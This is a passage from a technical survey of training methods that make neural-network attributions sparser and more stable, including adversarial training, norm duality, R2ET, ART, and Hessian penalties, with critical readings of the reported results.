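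The proof covers only one-layer models and uses "stability" in a narrow sense. The penalty measures the attribution of a change in the loss, while input-side stability compares two attributions that share a fixed baseline. Chalasani and colleagues argue only informally that these are similar. In the example, the two attributions with a baseline of (0, 0) also differ by 0.059 in total, but the features account for 0.027 and 0.032 of that difference rather than splitting it 2:1.

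The direction of a one-layer network's gradient is perfectly stable even before adversarial training. In deep networks the direction can change, and the theorem limits only how much the loss changes, so the effect of adversarial training on their stability has to be measured. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training can worsen output-side stability even as it improves input-side stability.

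### Adversarial training against a penalty on the weights

If the sparsity came only from the ℓ1 norm of the weights, a plain ℓ1 penalty on the weights should work as well as adversarial training. Chalasani and colleagues compared the two on three image datasets, using convolutional networks, and on two tabular datasets, using logistic regression to classify mushrooms as edible or not and emails as spam or not. The gains in the Gini index of IG and the losses of accuracy are relative to natural training without a penalty.

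| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Gini gain, ℓ1 on weights | Accuracy loss, adversarial | Accuracy loss, ℓ1 on weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 0.008 | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.57% | 1.51% |
| Mushrooms | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Spam | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

On the tabular data the two methods perform similarly, as the one-layer theory predicts. For spam the ℓ1 penalty is arguably the better choice, since it achieves most of the gain while losing only a ninth as much accuracy. On images the penalty hardly helps, probably because a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so setting a filter weight to zero doesn't remove any particular pixel from the calculation.

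The advantage of adversarial training is clearest on CIFAR-10, where it increased sparsity more than the penalty did and lost less accuracy, with a perturbation budget of only one grey level out of 255. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the penalised networks were more accurate, so the table alone doesn't show which method is better. Chalasani and colleagues also varied $\varepsilon$ and the strength of the penalty, and adversarial training gave more sparsity for a given accuracy on all four datasets they plotted. Results were similar for SHAP scores, calculated with a fast approximation called DeepSHAP. Adversarial training increased their sparsity by 0.06 on MNIST and 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.007 and 0.003 for the penalty.

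The gains on images are real but modest. The 4.7% drop in accuracy on Fashion-MNIST is large, although Chalasani and colleagues describe the losses in general as small.

### Choosing the norm

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so the one-layer derivation doesn't apply. For a small budget, though, the loss is roughly linear inside the box, and the input gradient takes the place of the weights:

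$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle\nabla_x\mathcal{L},\delta\rangle = \mathcal{L}(x) + \varepsilon\lVert\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\rVert_1$$

Adversarial training with ℓ∞-bounded perturbations acts as an ℓ1 gradient penalty but does not require differentiating twice. This is an instance of *norm duality*, in which limiting the perturbation in one norm penalises the gradient in another, called the dual norm. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

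For the earlier gradients (3, 4, 0, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5), if every feature can move by 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.7 for the first and 1.0 for the second, so training favours the sparse one. If the whole perturbation is instead limited to an ℓ2 length of 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 for both.

Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, turn this into a design method. They replace the fixed budget with a cost $h(\delta)$ on the perturbation, so that training minimises $\max_\delta\,[\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) - h(\delta)]$. To first order this equals $\mathcal{L}(x) + h^\star(\nabla_x\mathcal{L})$, where

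$$h^\star(v) = \sup_\delta\,\big(\langle v,\delta\rangle - h(\delta)\big)$$

is the *Fenchel conjugate* of $h$. A researcher can therefore choose a penalty for the gradient first and then work out which cost on the perturbation produces it. Besides the ℓ1 norm, Gong and colleagues use two penalties:

- The *group norm* divides the image into patches and adds up the ℓ2 norms of the gradient within each patch. It favours maps in which whole patches are blank. The matching attack has a separate ℓ2 budget for each patch.
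- The *elastic net* is $\varepsilon_1\lVert v\rVert_1 + \varepsilon_2\lVert v\rVert_2^2$. The matching attack can move each pixel by $\varepsilon_1$ for free and pays a quadratic cost for going further. A pixel with a gradient of 0.1 moves by $\varepsilon_1 + 2\varepsilon_2\times 0.1$, or 0.02 if $\varepsilon_1 = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.05$.

The linear approximation may be poor for realistic images. Gong and colleagues bound its error by a constant times the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the common limit of 8/255 on the change to each number allows an ℓ2 length of up to about 1.7, which is not obviously small.

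The experiments used EfficientNet classifiers on ImageNette. They measured the Gini index of the gradient and DiffROAR, a test that compares how much predictive information a dataset keeps when the highest-scored pixels are removed with how much it keeps when the lowest-scored pixels are removed. A higher DiffROAR score is better.

| Training | Gini index | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
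| Natural | 0.465 | 1.81% | 89.0% |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.01 | 0.567 | 2.95% | 90.5% |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.10 | 0.655 | 1.97% | 78.9% |
| Group norm, ε = 0.10 | 0.501 | 2.57% | 86.8% |
| Group norm, ε = 1.00 | 0.527 | 0.40% | 83.8% |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 0.574 | 3.24% | 87.7% |

A small ℓ1 budget made the gradients sparser without reducing accuracy. A budget ten times larger added almost as much sparsity again but lowered accuracy by over ten points, since the network can no longer use features that are predictive but easy to disturb. The larger budget also eliminated nearly all of the improvement in DiffROAR. With the largest group-norm budget, the maps were sparser than after natural training but scored much worse on DiffROAR, so Gong and colleagues' claim that their methods improve this score holds only for some settings. The Gini index is also not quite a fair measure for the group norm,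 which is meant to produce maps with few patches rather than few pixels.

On synthetic images, the sparser gradient maps of adversarially trained networks concentrated on the stronger evidence and left out weaker evidence. Each image had one region that determined the class and another that only showed where the object was. When only the first region counted as correct, adversarial training with the ℓ1 budget raised the maps' precision from 16% to 31% and their recall from 44% to 65%. When the second region also counted, recall fell from 9.9% to 6.4%.

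Gong and colleagues also argue that training is better than sparsifying a map afterwards. For their example image, a map sparsified afterwards had a Gini index of 0.72 but only 17% of the original gradient map's score on a removal test. The gradient map of an elastic-net network had a Gini index of 0.70 and a relative score of 100%, but this score is 100% by definition because the new network's gradient map is compared with itself.

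To first order, this kind of adversarial training has the same objective as a direct penalty on the gradient, yet the results looked different. In the maps that Gong and colleagues show, the direct penalty left the noise in place, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimising it. This fits the Neural LASSO's failure on CIFAR-10, but the evidence here is a handful of pictures. The number of steps used to search for the perturbation also matters. With the ℓ1 budget, a single gradient step produced sparser maps than several steps, although several steps solve the inner problem better. With the elastic net, several steps produced the sparser maps. The linear argument therefore explains the general trend but not these differences.

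The same approach can encourage properties other than sparsity. On photographs of birds, Gong and colleagues penalized the gradient more heavily at pixels that experts had not looked at. The overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the saliency maps and in the experts' gaze maps rose from 33% to 51%, and accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%.

### A proof for two layers

Duality describes what the loss penalises, but not what kind of network training produces. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes, labelled 0 and 1. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged.

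They use a variant of adversarial training that minimises the ordinary loss plus $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f) + \lambda R$. The last term is weight decay, a standard penalty on the squared weights. The middle one is a *total variation*, which for $n$ training examples $X_i$ with labels $Y_i$ is

$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f) = \frac{1}{n\varepsilon}\left(\sum_{Y_i=0}\Big[\sup_{B_\varepsilon(X_i)} f - f(X_i)\Big] + \sum_{Y_i=1}\Big[f(X_i) - \inf_{B_\varepsilon(X_i)} f\Big]\right)$$

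where $B_\varepsilon(X_i)$ is the set of allowed inputs around $X_i$. Each bracket measures how far a perturbation can push the output in the wrong direction. If the output for an example of class 1 is 0.8 and an attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can lower it to 0.7, the example contributes 0.1/0.1 = 1 to the average. This variant coincides with ordinary adversarial training for special losses, such as the absolute error, but not for the cross-entropy loss that most people use.

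The theorem concerns a limit in which the training set and the hidden layer grow without bound while $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero. The budget has to shrink slowly enough, and $\lambda/\varepsilon$ has to approach a positive number $\alpha$. For example, $n$ hidden units and $\varepsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$ satisfy the conditions. The networks that minimise the objective (strictly, a subsequence of them) then approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it has the smallest value of

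$$\int \lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1\,d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

The integral is the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient over the data. The second term, the Barron semi-norm, measures complexity as the smallest weight-decay penalty of any infinitely wide two-layer network that computes $f$. Among equally accurate classifiers, training picks the one that best combines small ℓ1 gradients with simplicity.

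The proof requires a loss that changes at a limited rate and classifiers that can do better than a constant prediction. It also assumes that some function with a finite Barron semi-norm achieves the lowest expected loss, and that the data have a continuous density that is positive throughout the input region. Photographs don't satisfy the last condition, since most combinations of pixel values never occur.

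Another limitation is that the rule for choosing among the best classifiers matters only if there is a tie. With the absolute error, there can be ties where both labels are equally likely. With cross-entropy, the expected loss is strictly convex in the network's output, so under the theorem's assumptions only one function can achieve the minimum, and the gradient term does not affect which function is selected in the limit. Any sparsity under cross-entropy has to come from training with finite data and a budget above zero, which is standard in practice but outside the theorem's scope.

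### Testing the role of the budget's shape

Lunk and colleagues also experimented with networks much deeper than two layers. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds for each budget, and analysed existing ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet. In both cases, larger budgets gave gradients with a smaller ℓ1 norm and more entries close to zero. Even small budgets, which hardly affected accuracy, made a clear difference. Very few entries were exactly zero, so the maps are sparse only in the sense that most scores are negligible.

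The Hoyer measure is better evidence than a count below a fixed threshold because it doesn't depend on scale. It rose with the budget on both datasets. In a smaller test with two-layer networks that distinguished frogs from ships, it was about 0.12 after natural training (with or without weight decay), 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the total-variation objective.

In the most informative experiment, Lunk and colleagues changed the shape of the budget by limiting the ℓ2 length of the perturbation on CIFAR-10. Training still changed the network's accuracy and the ℓ1 norm of its gradients, but the Hoyer measure did not rise, and it fell at larger budgets. Stronger weight decay hardly changed the Hoyer measure. These results match what norm duality predicts and rule out the simpler explanation that any robust or heavily regularised network has sparse gradients.

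Lunk and colleagues generated two-dimensional data in which the labels in a central square were assigned at random with equal probability, so the data did not determine where the boundary between the classes should run. Natural training drew a very wavy boundary through the square. Training against attacks with a separate budget for each feature produced boundaries made up largely of lines parallel to the axes, where only one feature affects the output. Training against attacks with an ℓ2 budget produced roughly diagonal boundaries, where both features affect the output.

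For deep networks, there is evidence for all of this but no proof. Lunk and colleagues note that the mathematical framework they used for two-layer networks has no counterpart for ordinary deep networks, although they expect the result to extend to deep residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. Their theorem also doesn't cover more than two classes, the original form of adversarial training, or integrated gradients, the attribution method for which Chalasani and colleagues first measured the effect. It requires weight decay to shrink in step with the budget, but they kept weight decay fixed in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

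## Penalties on changes in the attribution

Adversarial training defends a network's output, but an attacker can also target the explanation. In 2019, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that imperceptible changes to an image can drastically change the attribution while leaving the predicted class the same. Their attack takes repeated small steps, as PGD does, but instead of maximising the loss, it maximises the difference between the attributions before and after the change.

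An attacker can even choose the new explanation. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) shows photographs of birds that a network still classifies correctly after an attack has made their attribution maps resemble a map chosen in advance. A lender could use such an attack to make a refusal based on an applicant's address look like one based on debt.

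The obvious defence is to penalise the network when its attribution moves:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}(x,y)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}D\big(A(x),\,A(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is a measure of the difference between two attributions. Training has to search for the worst perturbation, as adversarial training does. This search is harder because the attribution is itself a gradient, so following its changes requires second derivatives. In a ReLU network these are zero almost everywhere, because the network is piecewise linear and its gradient changes only where the pieces meet. Singh and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with *softplus*, the smooth function $\ln(1+e^{\beta z})/\beta$, when they compute the attribution term. The classification loss still uses ReLU, so training stabilises the attribution of a slightly different network from the one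 that classifies.

### What to compare

Chen, Wu and others introduced robust attribution regularisation in 2019. It computes integrated gradients of the loss along the path from the original input to the perturbed one. Its IG-NORM objective adds the largest ℓ1 norm of these scores to the loss. IG-SUM-NORM also adds their signed sum, which equals the rise in the loss, so it is adversarial training with an extra attribution penalty. Chalasani and colleagues proved that, for a one-layer network, IG-NORM with $\lambda = 1$ is already equivalent to adversarial training.

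Singh and colleagues' method, ART, never compares two attributions. Instead it trains the gradient to resemble the image. Write $g(x)$ for the gradient of the correct class's score. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert\le\lVert g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\rVert+\lVert g(x)-x\rVert+\lVert\delta\rVert$$

If the gradient always stays within 0.3 of its image and the perturbation has length 0.1, the gradient can change by at most 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.7. The original and perturbed images are nearly the same, so gradients close to their own images must also be close to each other.

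In practice ART uses the angle between gradient and image, not the distance. Let $d$ be 1 minus the cosine of that angle, $y$ the correct class and $i^*$ the wrong class with the highest score. The penalty is

$$\ln\Big(1+e^{-\left(d(g^{i^*},x)\,-\,d(g^{y},x)\right)}\Big)$$

The penalty falls as the correct class's gradient becomes more similar to the image than the wrong class's gradient is, as measured by cosine similarity. It is 0.69 when the two cosines are equal, and 0.44 when they are 0.8 for the correct class and 0.2 for the wrong one. Each training step first searches for the perturbation of the image that raises the penalty most, then minimises the penalty and the classification loss together on the perturbed image.

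Singh and colleagues attacked the IG maps of networks trained in different ways. Each cell of the table gives the top-k overlap between the maps before and after the attack, then the accuracy on unperturbed images, both as percentages. SVHN contains images of house numbers, and GTSRB contains images of traffic signs.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | GTSRB | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 40.3 / 95.3 | 60.4 / 95.7 | 68.7 / 99.4 | 38.2 / 93.9 |
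| IG-NORM | – | – | 74.8 / 97.0 | 64.7 / 85.3 |
| IG-SUM-NORM | – | – | 74.0 / 95.7 | 66.3 / 82.4 |
| Adversarial | 69.0 / 87.3 | 39.7 / 92.8 | 86.1 / 98.4 | 80.8 / 92.6 |
| ART | 92.9 / 89.8 | 61.4 / 95.5 | 92.0 / 98.5 | 79.8 / 93.2 |

On both datasets where the table includes the IG penalties, ordinary adversarial training gave more stable explanations than they did and lost less accuracy, even though it wasn't designed for explanations. The figures come from the paper that introduced ART, a competing method, but ART also failed to beat adversarial training on Flower. ART's clearest success was on CIFAR-10. On SVHN it kept barely more of the top features than natural training, although the rank correlation over all pixels rose from 0.57 to 0.73.

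Under ordinary adversarial attacks on Flower, ART classified 33% of images correctly, compared with 70% for adversarial training. Singh and colleagues also describe the two methods' resistance to such attacks as comparable, which overstates ART's resistance on this dataset.

An explanation also doesn't have to resemble the image to be stable. The gradient of a one-layer network is perfectly stable but may look nothing like a photograph. Requiring the resemblance can even do harm. Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, point out that pixel values are high where the image is bright, so ART draws the attribution away from dark objects and towards bright spots in the background.

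### Concentrated attributions and weighted changes

Sarkar and colleagues start from an observation that connects stability with sparsity: in their studies, attributions spread evenly over the image were less robust than those localised on a few pixels. So they penalise spread as well as change. They convert the IG scores into positive shares that add up to 1, once for the correct class ($P_{\text{true}}$) and once for the most likely wrong class ($P_{\text{wrong}}$). With $U$ for equal shares, the penalty is

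$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\Vert\,P_{\text{wrong}})-\mathrm{KL}(U\,\Vert\,P_{\text{true}})$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training lowers it by concentrating the correct class's attribution and flattening the wrong class's. For four features with true-class shares of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and equal wrong-class shares, the penalty is −0.43. The conversion to shares uses exponentials, so multiplying every score by two makes the shares more unequal. A network can therefore lower the true-class term by enlarging its attributions, the reverse of the shrinking that gradient penalties encourage.

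A further term penalises changes in the attribution, and the penalty depends on their direction. If a perturbation moves a feature's score against its original sign, the penalty is the size of the change. If it moves the score further in its original direction, the penalty is the size of the change multiplied by the absolute value of the original score. In the loan example, the penalty is 0.1 if debt's score weakens from −0.6 to −0.5, and 0.06 if it strengthens to −0.7.

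Sarkar and colleagues want to protect important features most, but their rule can penalize a change that reorders the features less than one that doesn't. Suppose a perturbation changes the attribution of time in the current job from −0.1 to −0.25. This feature overtakes income, at −0.2, and becomes the applicant's second strongest reason for refusal, yet the penalty is only 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015. Strengthening debt by the same amount leaves the order unchanged but has a penalty of 0.09. Sarkar and colleagues report improvements of about 3% to 9% over earlier methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Flower and GTSRB.

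Plumb and others (2020) avoid second derivatives by penalising the network's outputs around each example. Their fidelity regulariser samples nearby inputs, fits a linear model to the network's outputs there, and penalises the squared error of the fit. If three nearby incomes give outputs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, a straight line fits them exactly and the penalty is zero. For outputs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, the best line is flat at 0.3 and the average squared error is 0.02. When the line fits well, its weights accurately explain how the network behaves near the example. Their stability regulariser penalises differences between the output at the example and the outputs at its sampled neighbours. This is simpler, but it discourages the network from responding to features that ought to matter. They judged the resulting networks by the fidelity and stability of linear explanations fitted after training.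 Random sampling, like training on random noise, gives less protection against a deliberate attack.

### Protecting the top of the ranking

People usually read only the top few features, and the distance between two attributions doesn't reliably show whether these are still the same features. In the loan example, the scores have sizes (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) for debt, income, job and address. If debt rises to 0.9, the ℓ2 distance is 0.3, but the top two features are the same. If income falls to 0.14 and job rises to 0.16, the distance is only 0.08, but job replaces income in the top two.

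Chen, Guo and colleagues introduced R2ET, a training method for this problem, in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) and revised it in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (2024). R2ET works on the gaps between feature scores. If the $d$ features are numbered from the highest score to the lowest, the gap between features $i$ and $j$ is $h_{ij}(x) = A_i(x)-A_j(x)$. An attacker changes the top $k$ by making this gap negative for some feature $i$ in the top $k$ and some feature $j$ outside it.

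The quantity to protect is the *thickness*, the average gap along straight lines from $x$ to perturbed inputs. Computing it directly would take many backward passes per example, so R2ET uses a lower bound that depends only on the gap and the curvature at $x$ itself. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}-\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{d}h_{ij}(x)+\lambda_2\lVert H(x)\rVert_2$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose row $H_i$ gives the rate at which score $i$ changes as each input feature changes. The middle term widens the gaps and the last one slows their movement. Both together need two extra backward passes, whereas a search for the worst perturbation often takes 40 steps.

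The guarantee has the same two ingredients. No feature in the top $k$ can change places with one outside it as long as the perturbation satisfies

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\min_{i,j}\frac{h_{ij}(x)}{\max_{x'}\lVert H_i(x')-H_j(x')\rVert_2}$$

The attributions of income and job differ by 0.1. If this gap can shrink by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, a perturbation has to be longer than 0.2 to swap their order. The limit for the whole list is the smallest value found by dividing each gap by the maximum rate at which it can shrink.

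R2ET does not maximise this ratio, because Chen and colleagues found that doing so made training less stable and convergence harder. This matters because doubling all the gradients doubles both the numerator and the denominator, which leaves the guarantee unchanged, but it also doubles the training objective's reward for wide gaps. The guarantee also depends on the largest rate of change anywhere near $x$, while training penalises curvature only at $x$. The proof explains why wide gaps and low curvature help, but it doesn't give the bank a figure for how much perturbation a particular trained network can withstand.

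### Results under attack

Chen and colleagues attacked the explanations in two ways. One attack maximised the squared difference between attributions, and the other, a ranking attack, narrowed the gaps between the attributions of different features. On ADHD, a dataset of brain networks, a naturally trained network kept 81.1% of its top 50 features under the squared-difference attack but only 45.5% under the ranking attack, so tests that use only the weaker attack will make explanations look more stable than they are.

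The table gives the percentage of top features that survived the ranking attack, with the plain gradient as the attribution. The top list has eight features for the tabular datasets (Adult, Bank and COMPAS) and 50 for the others. BP is also a dataset of brain networks.

| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD | BP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 | 69.4 |
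| Curvature penalty only | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
| Gap term only | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 | 70.9 |
| R2ET (both) | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
| Training on attacked inputs | 68.4 | 80.0 | 84.2 | 56.0 | 61.6 | 59.4 | 72.0 |

The tabular datasets have only 16 to 28 features, so two random rankings would share between 29% and 50% of their top eight. On these datasets, the gap term accounts for most of the full method's effect, and on Bank the full method did worse than natural training. Replacing ReLU with softplus beat the full method on all three datasets, with 97.4%, 95.4% and 99.5%. On the two image datasets, a curvature penalty alone achieves about as much as R2ET. The combination is clearly better than either part only on ADHD, where the network's AUC also fell from 0.766 to 0.717.

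Gaps between features' attributions also matter without any special training. Chen and colleagues found that naturally trained models kept 97.9% of their top two features on Bank, where one feature has a much larger attribution than the rest, and 66.1% on COMPAS, where the second and third are close.

The ranking that R2ET protects may also be wrong. R2ET preserves the network's ranking from the previous training step, so a feature may stay at the top only because it ranked there early in training. Chen and colleagues checked faithfulness with three removal tests: how many top features must be removed before the prediction changes, how much the output changes without them, and how much it changes when only they remain. They conclude that R2ET's explanations are faithful. But removal scores are hard to compare across networks, and the first two tests favour any network whose output changes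 easily when features are missing.

### Why training on attacked inputs can backfire

On Adult, the network trained on attacked inputs kept 68.4% of its top features, compared with 87.6% after natural training. Chen and colleagues call this method adversarial training, but unlike the usual kind, it moves each training example one attack step in the direction that most disturbs its feature ranking. The network then learns to classify the moved example correctly. The loss has no term for the attribution, so it doesn't train the network to restore the ranking.

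Chen and colleagues blame the single-step search, which other researchers have found unstable. That may be part of the reason, but when Singh and colleagues used seven steps of ordinary adversarial training on SVHN, the top-k overlap still fell from 60.4% to 39.7%.

Narrow gaps between feature scores are a more general explanation. Under the squared-difference attack, the same Adult network kept 91.4% of its top features, compared with 87.7% for the natural network, but it had the lowest thickness of the eleven methods that Chen and colleagues compared. Its gaps were therefore probably narrow, which helps an attack on the ranking much more than an attack on the overall distance.

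Sparsity could make this worse. If a network relies on three features and the list has eight places, the other five go to features with scores near zero, which almost any perturbation can reorder. A fixed top-k list would then understate the stability of sparse explanations, though nobody has tested this on Adult. A shorter list, or one that ignores negligible scores, would measure their stability more fairly.

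The relative performance of the training methods also depends on the attribution method, although Chen and colleagues say it does not. With integrated gradients on Adult, natural training kept 71.8% of the top features, more than R2ET (54.0%) or any other alternative, so stabilising one attribution can leave another less stable.

### Explanations of flipped images

An explanation should also stay consistent with its input under some larger changes. If a photograph of a motorcycle is flipped from left to right, the explanation should flip with it. This property is called *equivariance*, and for a transformation $t$ it means that $A(t(x)) = t(A(x))$. Stability within a small neighbourhood doesn't guarantee equivariance, because the transformation may change the pixels a great deal.

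Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, train for stable attributions using LIMA, an explainer that doesn't rely on gradients. LIMA divides the image into regions and adds them one at a time to a blank picture. Each time, it picks the region with the best combined score for how strongly the visible regions support the predicted class, how confident the network is, and how little evidence the hidden regions contain. It stops when the visible regions alone give the class a score of 0.7.

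Training then flips the image and penalises the network whenever another region scores better than or nearly as well as the mirror image of the region LIMA originally chose at that step. A further term makes sure that the mirrored regions together also reach 0.7. The penalty applies only to images that the network classifies correctly and confidently, and only if the chosen regions are small enough. The method needs little extra memory because it never differentiates a gradient, but an epoch on ImageNet takes 5.4 hours instead of 2.6.

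Jiao and colleagues tested ViT-B/16, a vision Transformer, on 100 ImageNet classes. Their stability score, which is based on the overlap between the regions chosen before and after flipping, rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell only from 93.60% to 93.32%. The insertion score improved from 0.45 to 0.68 and the deletion score improved from 0.14 to 0.05. The larger ViT-L/16 showed the same pattern, with stability rising from 0.15 to 0.23.

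The stability result is less impressive than it looks, because smaller regions alone could account for much of the rise in the score. If the regions chosen before and after flipping together cover more than two-thirds of the image, Jiao and colleagues multiply their overlap by the fraction of the image left uncovered. On the full ImageNet, training reduced the average area of the chosen regions from 55% to 31% of the image. Regions placed at random would score about 0.08 at 55% and about 0.18 at 31%. Smaller regions do make the explanation sparser, which is useful but doesn't show that it is more stable. The exact area is also uncertain, because two tables in the paper give 37% and 24% for what appears to be the same network.

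The same explainer is also used both to train and to evaluate the network. LIMA searches for regions that support the prediction when shown and weaken it when hidden, and the insertion and deletion scores measure these same effects. Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based explainer not used in the training, provides a fairer check. Jiao and colleagues measured how often each explainer's highlighted region overlapped the labelled object. For ViT-B/16, the rate rose from 82.4% to 89.1% with LIMA but fell from 86.6% to 86.4% with Grad-ECLIP. For ViT-L/16, it rose with both explainers. The Grad-ECLIP rate rose from 49.1% to 55.9%, although an older method that trains on gradient-based maps did slightly better on this measure. The older method did not improve stability as measured with LIMA.

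There is some evidence that the networks themselves changed, not just LIMA's explanations of them. After the training, the average accuracy of two convolutional networks on cropped, rotated, warped and rescaled images rose, by 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 points for ConvNeXt-B. Their accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.12 and 0.30 points respectively, and ConvNeXt-B got slightly worse on cropped and rotated images.

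Jiao and colleagues also fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on the full ImageNet. Its accuracy fell from 81.4% to 77.2% with R2ET, but rose to 82.2% without any penalty and to 82.6% with their own method. They may have tuned R2ET less carefully than their own method, but a loss of four points is hard to reconcile with "for free" in the title of the R2ET paper.

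## Lowering curvature to steady the gradients

When a network has low curvature, its gradient varies slowly with the input, so its gradient explanations are stable without a penalty on the explanations. R2ET penalises curvature to keep the ranking of features by importance stable. Other methods lower curvature through the activation function, the size of the weights, the architecture or the learning rate.

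### How far the gradient can move

Bhusal and colleagues work out the simplest case, a one-layer network $f(x) = H(\langle w,x\rangle)$ with a smooth activation function $H$. Its gradient is $H'(s)\,w$, where $s = \langle w,x\rangle$. If the input moves to $x'$ and $s$ becomes $s'$, the gradient changes by

$$|H'(s')-H'(s)|\,\lVert w\rVert \;\le\; \sup|H''|\,|s'-s|\,\lVert w\rVert \;\le\; \sup|H''|\,\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

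The first inequality holds because the slope $H'$ can't change faster than the largest value of its derivative. The second holds because $s$ changes most when the input moves in the direction of $w$. The weights enter the bound twice because large weights turn a small step in the input into a large change in $s$, and then multiply the resulting change in slope.

For a sigmoid, the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, the largest value of $|H''|$ is about 0.096. With $\lVert w\rVert = 4$ and a step of length 0.1, the gradient can change by at most 0.096 × 16 × 0.1, or about 0.15. Halving the weights divides this bound by four, to about 0.04. But it also halves the gradient at any given slope $H'$, so the bound relative to the gradient's size is only halved.

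Integrated gradients have a similar bound, $\big(\sup|H'|\,\lVert w\rVert + \tfrac12\sup|H''|\,\lVert w\rVert^2\lVert x-u\rVert\big)\lVert x'-x\rVert$. It is about 0.18 for the same sigmoid at a distance of 1 from the baseline. More than half of that comes from the first term, which does not depend on curvature. IG multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so its scores change with the input even in a linear model.

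A deep network combines many units with different weights, so its gradient can change direction as well as length. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) extends the bound to this case. It measures the Hessian by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If this norm is at most $K$ everywhere, a step of length 0.1 changes the gradient by at most $0.1K$.

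### Why ReLU networks need different treatment

A ReLU network's Hessian is zero almost everywhere, but its gradient jumps wherever two of its linear pieces meet. In the one-feature network of Nielsen and colleagues, $f(x) = 1-\max(0,1-x)$, the gradient is 1 at $x = 0.99$ and 0 at $x = 1.01$, yet the second derivative is zero at both points. The gradient changes only at $x = 1$, where the second derivative doesn't exist, so a Hessian penalty at the training examples would be zero and have no effect on training.

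Softplus with parameter $\beta$ spreads this bend over a short distance. Its second derivative is at most $\beta/4$. With $\beta = 10$, the gradient in the example goes from 0.525 to 0.475 between the same two points. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound $\beta/4$ goes to infinity.

### Softplus, weight decay and a Hessian penalty

Softplus is one of three methods that Dombrowski and colleagues propose. Weight decay is another. For a fully connected network with $L$ layers and weight matrices $W_l$, they prove that

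$$\lVert\nabla^2 f\rVert_F \le \sum_{m=1}^{L}\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{m}\lVert W_l\rVert_F^2\prod_{l=m+1}^{L}\lVert W_l\rVert_F\Big)\,\Sigma_1^{L+m-2}\,\Sigma_2$$

where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the largest first and second derivatives of the activation function. With one layer this is the earlier bound. With ten layers, halving every weight lowers the bound by a factor of at least 2,048. Most of that is shrinkage, though, because the corresponding limit on the gradient's length falls by a factor of 1,024. A version of the bound for ReLU networks depends only on the weights, so weight decay should help there as well.

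The third method adds the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian to the loss. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass per input feature, which is 3,072 passes for a CIFAR-10 image. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate it instead:

1. Draw a vector $v$ of independent random numbers from a standard bell curve.
2. Compute the gradient and take its inner product with $v$, which gives a single number.
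3. Differentiate that number with respect to the input. The result is the Hessian multiplied by $v$.
4. Take the squared length of the result. Its average over random $v$ is exactly the squared Frobenius norm.

Two backward passes per example are enough because the noise averages out over a batch. Chen and colleagues also tested a variant that penalises only the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the most curved direction.

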